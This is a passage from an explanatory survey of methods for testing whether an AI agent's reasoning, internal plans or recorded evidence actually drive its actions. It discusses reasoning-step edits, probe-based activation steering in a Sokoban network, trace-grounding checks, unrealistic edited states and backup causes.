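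The sample size is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but later gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 reasoning traces. The percentages in the table can't come from those 30 traces alone, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35.

The paper also does not describe testing an irrelevant change as a baseline, such as rewording the first step without changing its meaning. If two unedited runs gave mathematical answers with a similarity of only 0.8, for example, much of the edit's apparent effect would be ordinary variation.

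A more basic problem is that the agent rewrote all the later steps after the edit. Khanzadeh notes that it often recognized the contradiction and returned to its original view. Suppose the altered step says that a triangle has four sides, the next step corrects this, and the agent answers "three". That answer may have depended on the correction, which is also part of the reasoning. The experiment shows that the original first step wasn't necessary for the answer, but not that the reasoning as a whole had no influence.

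A tester could separate these possibilities by running the experiment twice. In one run, the agent rewrites the later steps, and the tester measures the overall effect of the edit, including any repair. In the other, the tester keeps the original later steps to measure the direct effect of the altered step, although the resulting text may contradict itself.

Khanzadeh's agent usually overcame a false step, whereas Jia's models usually followed a decisive field even when it came from the wrong event. The most likely explanation is that they differed in whether they had another source for the answer. A model can answer a question about climate change from its training, without the first step. Jia's models had no other source for the right action, because the experimenter had chosen which action was right. The results for mathematics fit this explanation, since a model is less likely to have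 memorized the result of a particular calculation. Whether written reasoning controls an answer may therefore depend on the question as much as on the model.

### Altering a plan inside a network

Some variables appear in neither a readable field nor the agent's text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) looks for such variables in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model of the game.

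The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Together, the predictions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken.

A probe can decode this route accurately even if the network doesn't use it, so the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route. They could then steer the agent into following the new route. This is good evidence that the representation helps control the agent's moves, and that the researchers identified its meaning well enough to edit it.

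The method partly addresses the problem that MuZero's internal numbers have no assigned meanings. But a probe can find only a quantity that someone thought to look for. A tester also needs to compare the edit with random changes of the same size, since disturbing a network may alter its moves for reasons unrelated to the plan.

### Comparing actions with recorded evidence

Sometimes a decision can't be rerun, for example because a web page has changed or a vendor has withdrawn the model. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to examine such decisions using only the recorded steps. A program breaks the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent next acts as if a requirement is settled, and whether the record contains evidence that settles it.

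Suppose a user asks when a film's director was born. The agent first has to identify the director. If it then searches for "Jane Doe date of birth", it is acting as if the director is Jane Doe, whether or not the record supports this.

| The agent acts as if the director is known | The record identifies the director | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | grounded |
| yes | no | ungrounded |
| no | yes | missed evidence |
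| no | no | genuine gap |

The full scheme has eight combinations because it separates evidence in the agent's own notes and search terms from evidence returned by its tools. This separation helps when an agent repeats its own guess until it looks like a finding.

Vineis and colleagues processed 548 traces from three kinds of agent answering questions with tools. For 32 of the traces, they compared the program's reports with versions that people had built from the same traces. Under their strict measure, any error about a requirement at a given step made that entry wrong. The program's reports scored 0.816 on average. When the same language model filled in the whole report from a single prompt, the average was 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero. Since the model was the same, the gain came from dividing the work into small steps and checking every reference to the record.

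People also judged whether written explanations were faithful to the traces. They rejected 46% of the explanations the model wrote directly from a trace, and none of those based on the program's reports.

Here, though, "faithful" means true to the recorded steps. A "grounded" verdict shows only that the agent had the evidence. The agent might have ignored the search result and remembered the director's name from training. An "ungrounded" action may rest on knowledge that the agent never wrote down. The program also can't take into account a search result that the log omits.

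If the agent is still available, an experiment can settle the question. The tester could replace "Jane Doe" with "John Smith" in the search result and rerun the next step. If the agent then looks up John Smith's date of birth, the search result controlled its action. The program could help testers choose which steps to test by identifying those where the agent seemed to rely on a particular piece of evidence.

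### States the agent never meets

An edit can put an agent in a situation that would never arise in use. Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot, and its inputs include the battery level and the number of stretches since the last charge. Each stretch uses two points, so after 40 stretches the battery is at about 20. If a tester changes the battery level to 90 but leaves the count at 40, the network receives a combination that never occurred in training. It might output "wait" arbitrarily, and the tester might wrongly conclude that a high battery level makes the robot cautious.

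The problem is smaller with written branches because anyone can read how they handle any combination. But even a rule-based agent can fail in an impossible state. Removing a fact sometimes left Debrief's simulated pilot unable to continue, and Debrief had to distinguish this from the pilot's ordinary pauses in problem-solving.

Déletang and colleagues point out that an edit may force a change the system would never make by itself, such as a tile of lava suddenly appearing next to the agent. Ordinary runs contain no data on what happens next, so testers have to run the agent again, starting from the altered state.

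To make the altered state more realistic, the tester could copy values from another recorded decision, taking both the battery level and the count from a moment when the robot had just charged. But the tester has then changed two variables and can't tell which one mattered. The distinction has no effect on the robot's ordinary behavior if the two always change together in use. It starts to matter when something separates them, such as a mechanic fitting a fresh battery halfway through a round. Similarly, Agent A's reliance on the floor was harmless until someone moved the pill.

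### Backup causes

An edit may also leave the action unchanged even though the reported variable produced it. This happens when something else would have produced the same action, as when the robot's battery was low and "recharge" also had the highest value. Jia's milder removal may have had a small effect for a similar reason, if some of the decisive information remained elsewhere in the prompt.

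In other cases, the agent restores the original cause after the edit. When Debrief deleted a fact, the simulated pilot often inferred it again from the remaining facts and made the same decision. Debrief had to detect this to avoid classing an essential fact as irrelevant. Similarly, Khanzadeh's agent corrected a false step of reasoning.

Because of these backups, a negative result is usually weaker evidence than a positive one. If a realistic edit to the variable changes the action as predicted, and irrelevant edits don't change it, the variable influences the action in that situation. If the action stays the same, the tester still has to look for another copy of the information, another sufficient cause or a process that compensated for the edit.

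Repairs are the easiest of these to detect. Suppose the robot's program rereads the battery sensor just before each choice. A tester sets the register to 80, the program overwrites it with 15, and the robot recharges. The tester could wrongly conclude that the battery level has no influence, because the robot never used the altered value. Logging the register at the moment of choice would reveal the overwrite, and the tester could then repeat the experiment with the sensor reading held at 80.
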